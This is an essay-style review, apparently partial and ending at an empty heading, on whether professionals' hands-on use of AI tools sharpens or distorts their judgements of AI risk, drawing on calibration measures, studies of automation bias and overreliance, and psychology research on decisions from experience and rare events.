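# Whether hands-on familiarity with AI tools improves or distorts professionals' risk judgements

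## Hands-on familiarity, risk judgement and calibration

Doctors, lawyers, officials and managers increasingly judge the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) partly from having used it. Many of the tools they use are chatbots, which run on large language models, AI systems trained on text to produce text. Hands-on familiarity is the experience people gain from using such tools themselves, rather than from reading about them or studying how they work. A risk judgement is an estimate of how likely an AI failure is and how bad it would be. Hospitals, courts and legislatures have to decide whose opinion of AI to listen to, so it matters to them whether hands-on familiarity improves these estimates.

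People disagree about whether hands-on familiarity with AI tools improves or distorts professionals' risk judgements, and both views sound plausible. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reported the complaint that politicians cannot grasp how rapidly AI is changing if they do not use it. Lundblad and Allen (2026), who host a podcast on technology policy, argue more broadly that anyone who regulates a technology needs to understand it firsthand. Firsthand use can help because someone who uses a chatbot on material she knows well has a good chance of catching it making something up, and a sales presentation probably would not have taught her that it does this.

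On the other side, van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, argues that sustained use can weaken professional judgement, because people who hand their reasoning to a tool get less practice at it and come to trust confident output too much. The article is a commentary, though, and much of its evidence comes from medicine and the general public rather than from psychologists. Another concern is that a run of good answers makes checking feel like wasted effort, and people don't learn from errors they never notice. Both accounts could easily be true of the same person, who over a year might learn to recognise obvious failures but grow careless about checking for hidden ones.

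### Familiarity, knowledge, expertise and training

"Experience with AI" can mean hands-on familiarity, AI knowledge, domain expertise or formal training, and a person can have one without the others. A purchasing manager who has asked a chatbot to summarise supplier contracts every working day for a year has hands-on familiarity, but possibly nothing else, since he has no legal background and does not know how the chatbot works. A hospital statistician who has taught herself how image-recognition systems learn and where they tend to fail has AI knowledge, which many researchers call AI literacy and measure with a quiz or a self-rating. She may never have used the hospital's screening tool and could not read a mammogram. A radiologist who has read mammograms for twenty years in a clinic without AI has domain expertise, meaning skill in the task itself. An official who took a compulsory half-day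 course on AI and has forgotten most of it has formal training.

Doctors' use of AI has outpaced their training in it. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. In the same survey, 92% wanted more education and training on AI, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Use Among Physicians Has Doubled, AMA Survey Finds*. The most common uses were summarising medical research and writing up care. A doctor who says that AI has proved reliable in her practice may well be talking about summaries and notes, and her experience with those is only weak evidence of how reliable a diagnostic tool would be.

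Researchers who measure AI knowledge and AI experience separately find that groups can differ much more in one than in the other. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.53 for AI knowledge and the comparison group 0.27. For AI experience, the averages were closer, at 0.38 and 0.29. Measuring experience alone would have missed most of the difference between the groups. Besides the use of AI applications, the experience score also counts programming and having a technical degree.

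### What the judgement is about

Professionals may be asked to judge whether a particular AI output is wrong, how often a tool fails and on what sort of task, or how dangerous AI is to their institution or to society. Hands-on familiarity affects each of these judgements differently.

Fortune (2026) interviewed a lawyer named Bloch about workers who avoid AI. She had tried AI for legal research and found that it made things up, even in products custom-built for legal work. This is a judgement about the tools, based on outputs she had been able to check. She also worried that lawyers who were already bad at finding case law would be bad at using AI, and that judges would sanction them for false citations. This forecast about her profession may be right, but it depends on how other lawyers behave, which she could not learn from her own trials.

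Someone can be good at one of these judgements and poor at another. An associate who looks up every citation will catch the false ones, but she may have little idea how often the tool invents cases in fields she never works in. A manager with a year of error logs knows the tool's failure rate quite well but could not say which of this morning's outputs is wrong. Feedback, meaning reliable information after the fact on whether an output was correct, is easiest to get for a single output. There is hardly any for AI's effect on society, and people's judgements of that effect also depend on how much they dread it and how much control they feel they have over it.

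Hands-on familiarity also depends on which AI a person has used. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reported that US Senate offices have chatbots but no authorisation to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the safety debate. A senator could follow the advice to use AI every day and still have no direct experience of the systems the legislation is about.

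Survey data suggest that heavy use of AI does not lead to one particular view of its wider risks. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults. Among those under 30, 66% used chatbots and 48% expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years. Among Asian adults, 70% used chatbots but only 24% expected a negative effect. These are group averages, so they don't show how using AI more affects an individual's opinion, and it is too early to know whether either forecast is right.

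### Scoring a judgement

Judgements about AI outputs, and to some extent about AI tools, can be scored as right or wrong. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which discusses AI-assisted work, gives the example of a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements and is right on about 70% of them. Discrimination is the ability to tell the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, illustrate the difference with a system that is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because it attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time.

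The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, captures both properties in one number. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of judgements, pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and oᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect.

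Suppose an AI tool gives 100 answers, of which 75 are right, and three users state how likely each answer is to be right.

| User | Stated confidence | Brier score | Calibrated? | Picks out errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for every answer | 0.21 | No, overconfident | No |
| B | 75% for every answer | 0.1875 | Yes | No |
| C | 90% for 80 answers (72 right), 15% for 20 answers (3 right) | 0.0975 | Yes | Mostly |

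User A is off by 0.1 on each of the 75 right answers and by 0.9 on each of the 25 wrong ones. The mean squared gap is (75 × 0.01 + 25 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.21. User B knows the tool's error rate exactly and scores a little better. But B has no reason to recheck one answer before another, and rechecking 20 at random would find about five of the 25 errors. If C rechecks the 20 answers she rated 15% likely to be right, she finds 17 of the errors. Long use of a tool might well teach someone like A its overall error rate, but to pick out likely errors as C does, a user also needs some sign in the answer or the task that goes with error.

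The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Users A and B score 0.5, and C scores 0.82.

Real people have resembled B much more than C. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants' AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was about 0.59 or 0.60 for all three models. The models' own internal confidence, which participants could not see, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

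Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but the choice of questions weakens this finding. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which left the models right only 50% to 55% of the time. A participant with a fair idea of a chatbot's usual accuracy could therefore still have appeared overconfident. The low AUC is harder to explain this way. However, the models are old and most participants lacked expertise in the questions, so the figures provide a baseline for lay people but don't show what a specialist can do with a current system.

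When discrimination is weak, avoiding most errors means discarding many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time, like the tool in the example, with well-calibrated confidence and an AUC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% by discarding low-confidence answers also removed 52% of the right ones. At an AUC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. They were writing about models filtering their own answers, but the same arithmetic applies to a professional deciding which answers to use.

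A rater can discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a rater whose confidence always separates right responses from wrong ones, but who still gives the wrong ones 99%. If such a person gave 100% to the 75 right answers above and 99% to the 25 wrong ones, the Brier score would be about 0.245, worse than User A's. Anyone who took those ratings at face value would check nothing, though a colleague who knew the rater's habit could use them to find every error.

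The Brier score mixes the two properties, so a good score does not reflect calibration alone. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the score to rank fifteen models and one human tester by calibration. The human answered 70.5% of the questions correctly and scored 0.105, close to the best model score. The most accurate model, at 82.7%, did not have the best score. This is decent evidence that knowing more and knowing when one is wrong are different abilities, though it comes from a single person.

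The score barely distinguishes a user who allows for rare errors from one who rules them out, and this matters more as tools improve. If a tool is wrong once in 100 answers, a user who always says 99% scores 0.0099 and a user who always says 100% scores 0.01. The score also doesn't measure how bad an error would be, which is half of a risk judgement.

### Following and rejecting advice

Professionals seldom state probabilities. They act on the AI's output or they don't, and researchers usually classify the result like this:

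| | Professional follows the advice | Professional rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advice is right** | Correct use | Underreliance; the tendency behind it may be algorithm aversion |
| **AI advice is wrong** | Overreliance; the tendency behind it may be automation bias | Correct rejection |

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Automation bias is a tendency to follow automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, and its strength may vary with a person's AI experience. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition, which covers commission errors (acting on wrong advice) and omission errors (missing a problem because the system did not flag it). An omission error counts as overreliance only if the system's silence is treated as advice that nothing is wrong. Algorithm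 aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject algorithmic advice that is good enough to follow.

One bad outcome does not establish either tendency. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings that contained made-up quotes and misstated case outcomes, which the R Street Institute, a US think tank, attributes to automation bias. The judges certainly relied too much on the tools, despite their great domain expertise. But anyone who sensibly follows a tool that is nearly always right will sometimes accept an error. Calling that a bias requires knowing how accurate the tool was and how much checking the stakes called for, which for a court ruling is presumably more than these received.

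Rates in such studies depend heavily on which trials the researchers include in the denominator. Kahn and colleagues had people identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, gave them advice, and let them change their answer. Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials analysed, including those with correct advice, and cadets did so in 3.9%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets.

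The algorithm aversion figures that Kahn and colleagues report, 45.1% and 44.4%, are probably less alarming than they look. They counted a participant as following advice only if she switched her answer. They describe limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the 1,592 trials they report for the public are about as many as the design would produce for all the easier rounds with AI advice. If the analysis did include all those rounds, the 45% includes many people who identified the aircraft correctly at first and had no reason to switch.

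The remedy is to record what the person thought before seeing the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) list the eight possible combinations of a right or wrong first answer, advice and final decision. Under one of the approaches they review, only the four in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness can be used to assess reliance, because in the others the person and the machine may simply have agreed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, divides its results this way and reports that AI misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, while teams missed 3.9% of their chances to take a correct answer from it. When the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, they misled teams more than 10% of the time.

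Users who grow more distrustful of a tool can become worse at judging its reliability. Suppose User A reads about the withdrawn rulings and drops from 90% to 40% confidence in every answer. Her Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.31, and because she is equally confident in every answer, she still cannot tell the wrong ones from the right ones. If she now rejects every answer, she also loses the 75 that are right.

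Surveys of trust cannot detect this, because they record attitudes and have no right answers to compare them with. Trust is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload, so a doctor with a full waiting room may use a tool she doubts. In the AMA survey, the share of doctors who think AI helps them look after patients better rose from 65% in 2023 to more than 75% in 2026. That rise could be complacency, but it could equally be a correct response to better tools.

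Experiments that score people's decisions against the truth are therefore the better evidence, but few have tested professionals. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Most measured reliance at fixed points, and few tracked how it develops as people get used to a tool.

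## What users can learn from the AI failures they see

Someone who uses an AI tool for a year sees a sample of its outputs, and her estimate of how often it fails can be only as good as that sample. Serious failures may be too rare to appear in it, and she will overlook some that do appear. She also chooses what to use the tool for, so the tasks it handles worst tend to drop out of the sample.

### Rare failures

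Suppose a tool makes a serious error in a fraction p of its uses, independently each time. The chance that a user sees none in n uses is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 1,000 and she has used the tool 500 times, this comes to about 0.61. Out of 1,000 such users, about 606 have never seen a serious error. About 303 have seen exactly one, so their observed rate is 1 in 500, twice the true rate. The other 90 or so have seen two or more, so their observed rate is at least four times the true rate. No user's observed rate can match the true rate, because the expected number of errors in 500 uses is one half.

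Two colleagues can therefore disagree completely about a tool without either of them being careless. Their employer can judge the tool more accurately by pooling users' reports. If all 1,000 users report every error, the combined record will cover 500,000 uses and about 500 errors, which gives an error rate very close to the true one.

A record of n uses without a failure puts an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, by which the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The 3 comes from finding the failure rate p that would leave only a 5% chance of no failures in n uses. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

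| Uses | Chance of seeing no serious error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Highest rate that a clean record still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 6% |
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

After 500 uses without a serious error, the true rate could therefore still be as high as six in every 1,000. That is probably acceptable for meeting summaries but far too high for drug doses. Lowering the upper limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 uses without a serious error. At ten uses per working day, that is more than a year, and the supplier may well have replaced the model by then.

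Even these ceilings are optimistic, because the formula assumes that every use is independent. Five hundred summaries of nearly identical supplier contracts are much less evidence than 500 summaries of varied documents.

### Errors that go unnoticed

A user can count only the errors she catches:

observed failure rate = true failure rate × share of errors detected

If a tool is wrong 5% of the time and a user notices one error in five, its error rate will look to her like 1%. Missed errors also affect how she should read a clean record. If she detects one error in five, 500 uses without a noticed error are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%, compared with 0.6% under the rule of three alone. She can't work out this correction from her own records, because they don't include the errors she missed.

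Changes over time are even harder to interpret. Suppose that in January the tool is wrong 5% of the time and a user catches half of its errors, so she sees a failure rate of 2.5%. By December the tool's error rate has fallen to 4%, but she has grown used to the tool and catches only one error in ten, so she sees a failure rate of 0.4%. The tool seems to her about six times as reliable, but the share of outputs with errors she misses has risen from 2.5% to 3.6%.

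The errors people catch are also unlikely to be typical, because a link that leads nowhere is much easier to spot than a plausible wrong figure in a good summary.

### Tasks people give up on

Suppose an associate in a law firm uses an AI tool equally often for drafting emails, where it fails 1% of the time, and for finding case law, where it fails 20% of the time. Overall, it fails in 10.5% of her uses. After a few bad citations, she sensibly stops using it for case law. A year later, she has recently used it almost entirely for email and has seen it fail about 1% of the time. That figure is right for her own use, but it would be badly wrong as an answer to a partner who asks her whether the new associates can rely on the tool for research.

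Users who give up on a tool can also keep too harsh an opinion of it. Suppose a tool fails 5% of the time on some task, and every user stops using it for that task at the first failure. Within ten tries, 40% of users will have stopped, while the other 60% will have seen no failures. Those who stopped will have seen failure rates of 10% or more, and since they are no longer trying the tool, nothing will correct that impression, even if the next version is much better.

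### Decisions from experience

The arithmetic so far doesn't show what people do with the samples they get. Psychologists have studied this for more than twenty years as "decisions from experience", choices in which people learn the odds by watching outcomes instead of reading a description.

The experiment that set off much of this research is by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between two gambles, or between a gamble and a sure thing. Half the students read the odds and the payoffs. The other half saw two unmarked buttons. Each click on a button drew one outcome from its gamble, and they could click as often as they liked before choosing which one to play for real money. There were six problems, each answered by 25 students per group. Three of them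 went like this:

| Choice | Rare event | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 points, or 3 points for sure | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points, or a sure loss of 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points, or 3 points for sure | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |

In all six problems, the students who had sampled chose as if the rare event mattered less than its odds warranted. The average difference between the groups was 36 percentage points. The second row most resembles using an AI tool, because the choice is between a small certain loss, such as the time spent checking every answer, and a small chance of a large loss. Most students who read the odds accepted the certain loss, while most who sampled took the risk.

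The main reason seems to be that the students sampled so little. They clicked a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its odds would imply. In the large-loss problem, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent outcomes also had more influence than earlier ones. The later half of the outcomes a student saw predicted 75% of the final choices and the earlier half only 59%, so a loss seen early had lost some of its influence by the time of the decision.

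Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this could lead doctors and parents to disagree about vaccination. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, while few doctors have ever seen a case. The doctor is right to be relaxed here, because the vaccine is worth having even at that risk. Underweighting a rare event does harm only when the event is bad enough to change the decision.

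Researchers disagreed about how much of the effect is psychological. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the same data using prospect theory, a standard model of choice in which people give small probabilities too much weight. The model fitted only 27% of the choices made after sampling when it used the true odds, but 69% when it used the odds each student had seen. That was slightly more than the 63% it fitted among students who had read the odds. In a replication with 46 students, people's estimates of the probabilities closely matched what they had sampled (median correlation 0.97), so they had remembered their samples correctly even though the samples were unrepresentative.

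Later evidence suggests that small samples explain most of the effect, though probably not all of it. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points, much smaller than in the original experiment. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and nearly zero when both were risky. Small samples were the largest cause, and in 36% of trials people stopped before they had seen every possible outcome. But some gap remained when researchers nearly eliminated sampling error, and Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, also found that people underweighted rare events without sampling error.

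Another part of the effect comes from people not knowing which outcomes are possible. Hadar and Fox (2009) argue in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* that this largely explains the gap between the two. If they are right, news reports about invented citations help even a lawyer who has never come across one, because she then knows to look for them.

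Knowing an event is possible, or even overestimating its probability, doesn't guarantee caution. In Barron and Yechiam's *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (2009), participants chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. On average, they estimated the chance of the larger loss at about 25%, which would have made the gamble clearly the worse option, but they mostly gambled anyway.

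Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, repeated this with 412 students in three experiments. Their explanation is that most participants seem to have believed the losses followed a pattern. In the two larger experiments, 77% of participants gave estimates that rose or fell with the number of rounds since the last loss. Just after a loss they thought another was unlikely, and they grew warier as the rounds went by. They gambled when they thought they were safe, which was most of the time. Afterwards, they recalled seeing about 15 large losses on average, when there had been 18.

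Something similar may happen with chatbots. A lawyer can sincerely say that chatbots often invent cases and still not look up the one in front of her, because she thinks she can tell when an invention is likely. That would be reasonable if she were good at telling. The participants had no way to tell when a loss was likely, because the losses were random.

Some differences in judgement between people who read the odds and people who sample outcomes are not errors. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, point out that a sample gives less information than a stated probability, even when the numbers match. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, seeing one success in five tries leaves a 26% chance that the true rate is below one in six, which a stated rate of 20% would rule out. In their experiments, people who had only samples responded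 to how strong the evidence was, and they chose the option with the better expected payoff more often than people who knew the exact odds.

The same calculation applied to 500 failure-free uses of an AI tool gives a 61% chance that its true failure rate is above 1 in 1,000. The calculation assumes that every failure rate is equally likely at the start, which is too pessimistic for a product that has passed any testing. Even so, it shows that much of the confidence in such a tool has to come from sources other than personal use.

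These experiments differ from office work in ways that suggest they understate the problem. Olschewski et al. (2023), in *The future of decisions from experience*, note that the field has mostly used two options and numerical feedback. Participants saw the true outcome of every click, whereas a chatbot's answer usually comes with no indication of whether it is right. The field also counts events with a probability of up to 20% as rare, but serious errors in a good AI tool are far less common than that.

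### Kind and wicked learning environments

Whether more practice helps depends on the feedback that comes with it. *Educating Intuition* (2001), by the psychologist Robin Hogarth, distinguishes kind learning environments, where feedback is prompt and accurate, from wicked ones, where it is missing, late or misleading. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for predicting typhoid in patients who did not yet have symptoms. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them himself, and each new case added to his reputation.

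In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists with opposite views of expert intuition, agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment has stable cues to what will happen and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess masters and experienced fire commanders meet these conditions, while people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts mostly do not. Kahneman and Klein warned that an expert's confidence is a poor sign of whether the conditions hold.

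AI tools give users quick feedback on some failures and late or no feedback on others. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code finds out within seconds whether it crashes, and over a few months she can learn which requests tend to produce code that crashes. If the code also has a security hole, she may find out next year or never. After the same hours of practice, her intuition deserves some trust about crashes but very little about security holes. A manager who has a chatbot summarise reports instead of reading them herself gets almost no feedback on whether the summaries are accurate.

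The cues can also change when the supplier releases a new model. A user may have learned that vague wording often went with invented facts. If the new model invents facts in precise, confident prose, her old rule will make her less careful when she needs to be more careful. Long experience with a product is less useful if the model behind it changes every few months.

### Near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that people often take a near miss as reassurance. It should be excellent feedback, since it reveals a weakness without doing harm. In one experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a storm. Those who learned that earlier drives through storms had done no damage were more willing to go ahead, although everyone was told the same odds of damage.

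Dillon and Tinsley later found, in work with Matthew Cronin, that people take fewer precautions after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that didn't happen, and more if they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

These experiments did not involve AI, but AI use probably produces many events that people could find either reassuring or alarming. A lawyer who discovers an invented case in her brief an hour before the deadline can conclude that her checks work or that she nearly misled a court. The right conclusion depends on how she found it. If she looks up every citation, the catch is some evidence that her procedure works. If she noticed the case only because she happened to know the judge, she was lucky and should think the tool more dangerous than she did before.

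### Reading a track record

When people can see an AI's successes and failures, they take even a short record seriously. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) ran an online experiment with 900 people. They analysed 810 of them, excluding the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight successes and failures and decided after each sequence whether to count on the ninth outcome being a success. All participants saw the same sequences, but one group learned that they came from AI models predicting share prices, another from people making the same predictions, and a third from dice.

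Participants were much more willing to count on the next outcome after five or six successes out of eight than after two or three. Their willingness rose by 56 percentage points for AI, 61 for human forecasters and 30 for dice. The small difference between AI and humans was significant in a regression on the individual choices, but not in a simple comparison of the groups. Whether the successes came early or late barely mattered for AI or humans, but with dice, people expected a run of recent successes to end.

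Participants thus took the AI's record as a sign of skill, much as they did a person's. But eight outcomes are weak evidence of skill, since a forecaster who tosses a coin gets at least five of eight predictions right 36% of the time. Herold and colleagues did not compare people's expectations with the process that generated the sequences, so the experiment shows that people reacted strongly but not how much of that reaction was excessive.

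Afterwards the participants learned how well they had done and chose either an AI or a human forecaster for one more round. The researchers had arranged the correct answers so that randomly chosen participants mostly did well and the rest mostly did badly. Among those who had been judging AI, 65% of the group set up to do well stayed with AI, compared with 47% of the group set up to do badly. Those who had been judging humans mostly switched to AI in both groups. These results show little sign of algorithm aversion, even though everyone in the AI group had just watched AI models fail about half the time.

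### Assistants that are always wrong

Herold's participants could see which predictions had failed. In November 2026, Jones, Wong and colleagues reported four experiments in which people had to work that out for themselves, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* These experiments are the most direct evidence so far on whether people learn from an AI's errors just by using it.

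Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. The questions were hard, and students got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers instructed it to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, whether or not that answer was true. On each of the first four questions, a helpful version argued for the right answer and an unhelpful version argued for the wrong one. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The researchers warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

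In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students followed the same procedure but didn't learn any of the answers. In both, the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about. The third experiment had 420 students and assigned feedback at random. Its fifth question was also a harder test, because it was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for the wrong answer.

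| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Adopted the helpful assistant's fifth answer | Adopted the unhelpful assistant's fifth answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: student sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: student sure and right | No | 38% | 48% |

When people got no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time (the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant). People who got feedback learned from it, but when they were unsure of their own answer, they still followed the unhelpful assistant 61% of the time, compared with the roughly 40% expected if they had switched by chance.

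People without feedback could still partly tell true claims from false ones. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant won over 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But those who had resisted a false claim did not trust the assistant less afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

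People's ratings of the assistant often reflected its reliability better than their use of it did. In the second experiment, they rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale) but relied on both equally. Students in the first experiment who received feedback gave the unhelpful assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but then still mostly took its advice. This is another reason not to assume that professionals who express doubts about AI use it carefully.

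The third experiment also suggests that accurate feedback on a few good answers can leave people worse prepared for the first bad one. When students were sure of a correct answer, those who had seen the helpful assistant proved right four times gave it up 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had received no feedback. That comparison was not among the planned tests, so it needs confirming. It does fit the arithmetic of small samples, since four right answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. That figure uses the same 5% standard as the rule of three, which is itself too rough for so few uses.

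In the fourth experiment, the researchers compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using US adults recruited online and giving them feedback throughout. On the first disagreement, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people and the human advisers 50%. After four right answers, GPT-5 persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. After a mixed record, it persuaded 55%. So trust in the model mostly started high and fell when people learned of its errors. If that holds outside the experiment, someone who trusts a chatbot after a year of use may have trusted it from the first day and seen nothing since to reduce that trust.

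The study differs from professional work in ways that could make professionals better or worse than its participants at judging an assistant. Participants earned nothing for right answers and the questions had no consequences, so a doctor or lawyer might well take more care. The assistant was designed to mislead, unlike ordinary tools. Participants received either perfect feedback or none, whereas professionals usually get some, late and incomplete. A professional can learn from hundreds of conversations instead of four, but the difference she needs to detect, perhaps between a tool that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time, is far smaller than the difference between always right and always wrong.

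## Generalising from a few successes and failures

The assistants that Jones and colleagues tested were consistently right or consistently wrong, so users only had to learn which kind they were using. Most tools do well on some tasks and badly on others, and nobody can try a tool on every task before relying on it. A lawyer who sees a chatbot summarise a lease correctly has to guess whether it can also summarise a merger agreement or work out the interest on a late payment. She will probably guess from how similar the tasks look to her, which may have little to do with how well the tool handles them.

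### From one answer to a belief about the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) break this guess into steps. A user starts with a belief about how likely a model is to answer some question correctly. She then sees the model's answer to a different question and may revise that belief. They use the term "human generalisation function" for how the observed answer changes her belief. Finally, she uses the model for every question where she puts its chance of answering correctly above a threshold.

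The threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a right answer gains her 1 and a wrong answer costs her α, using an answer that has probability p of being right gains her p − α(1 − p) on average. That is worth doing when

p > α / (1 + α)

If a wrong answer from a model would do as much harm as a right one would do good, a professional should use the model whenever she is more than 50% sure it is right. If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, she needs to be more than 99% sure.

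A more capable model can do worse under this arrangement, because people may give it questions it can't answer. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The user correctly concludes that the first model can do only arithmetic. Having seen the second do harder mathematics, she wrongly concludes that it can do all three. With 100 questions of each type, the results would be:

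| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

Model 2 is at least as good as Model 1 on every question, yet it is less accurate in use. The user gains 100 from Model 1 and 200 − 100α from Model 2, so Model 2 leaves her worse off if a mistake loses her more than a right answer gains her (α > 1).

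Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise by collecting 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and economics to logic puzzles. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs for which people were more likely to change it.

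On a separate set of test pairs, BERT predicted whether people's beliefs would change with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a prediction based only on whether the observed answer was right. This suggests that people generalise in regular ways. BERT also predicted that beliefs would change more often after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% against 32%). For example, if a model answers a simple question about colours correctly, people learn little about its ability to answer chemistry questions, but if it gets the colours wrong, they start to doubt that ability too.

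People can generalise in consistent ways and still be wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which position a player held after a series of swaps in a football team. Respondents who saw this answer became more confident that the model would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it failed.

Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models on how well people's beliefs about each model matched its right and wrong answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored worst, at 0.466. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca scored best, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

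This reversal is weak evidence, even apart from the age of the models. The gap is tiny, and the beliefs were BERT's predictions of what people would think. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score mostly measures how much people doubted the answers that were wrong, and giving fewer wrong answers adds almost nothing to GPT-4's score. Even a sensible user would trust a better model more in general, including on the questions it still gets wrong. The arithmetic and calculus example still describes well how the problem could arise, but these scores are weak evidence of how often it does.

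### Assuming that what is hard for people is hard for AI

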